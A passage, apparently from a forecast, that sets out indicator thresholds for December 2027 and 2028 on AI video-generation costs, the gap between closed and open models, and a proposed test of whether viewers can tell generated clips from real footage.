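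| December 2027 | An H100 rents for more than $4.40 an hour, and the fastest system still needs 8 seconds or more for that clip | Costs level off or rise |
| December 2028 | The clip costs more than 1.2 cents on the cheapest data-centre chip that can make it | Costs level off or rise |
| December 2027 | The best closed video model wins at least 75% of blind votes against the best open one, up from about 50% in October 2026 | The market divides |
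| December 2028 | Google's most expensive video with sound costs at least 16 times as much per second as its cheapest, up from 8 times in spring 2026 | The market divides |

The price ratio is evidence of a divided market only if the cheapest price has stayed at or below 5 cents a second. If both prices had risen, scarcity would be the better explanation.

These observations do not show whether viewers can tell the cheap clips from real footage. To test that, researchers would need to show viewers unselected clips, with sound and a mixture of scenes, that a fast open model made from text alone. If viewers' average accuracy fell below 55 percent by the end of 2028, that would mean the falling costs apply to realistic video in general. If it stayed above 65 percent, the falling costs would apply mainly to faces, short speeches and other easy material.
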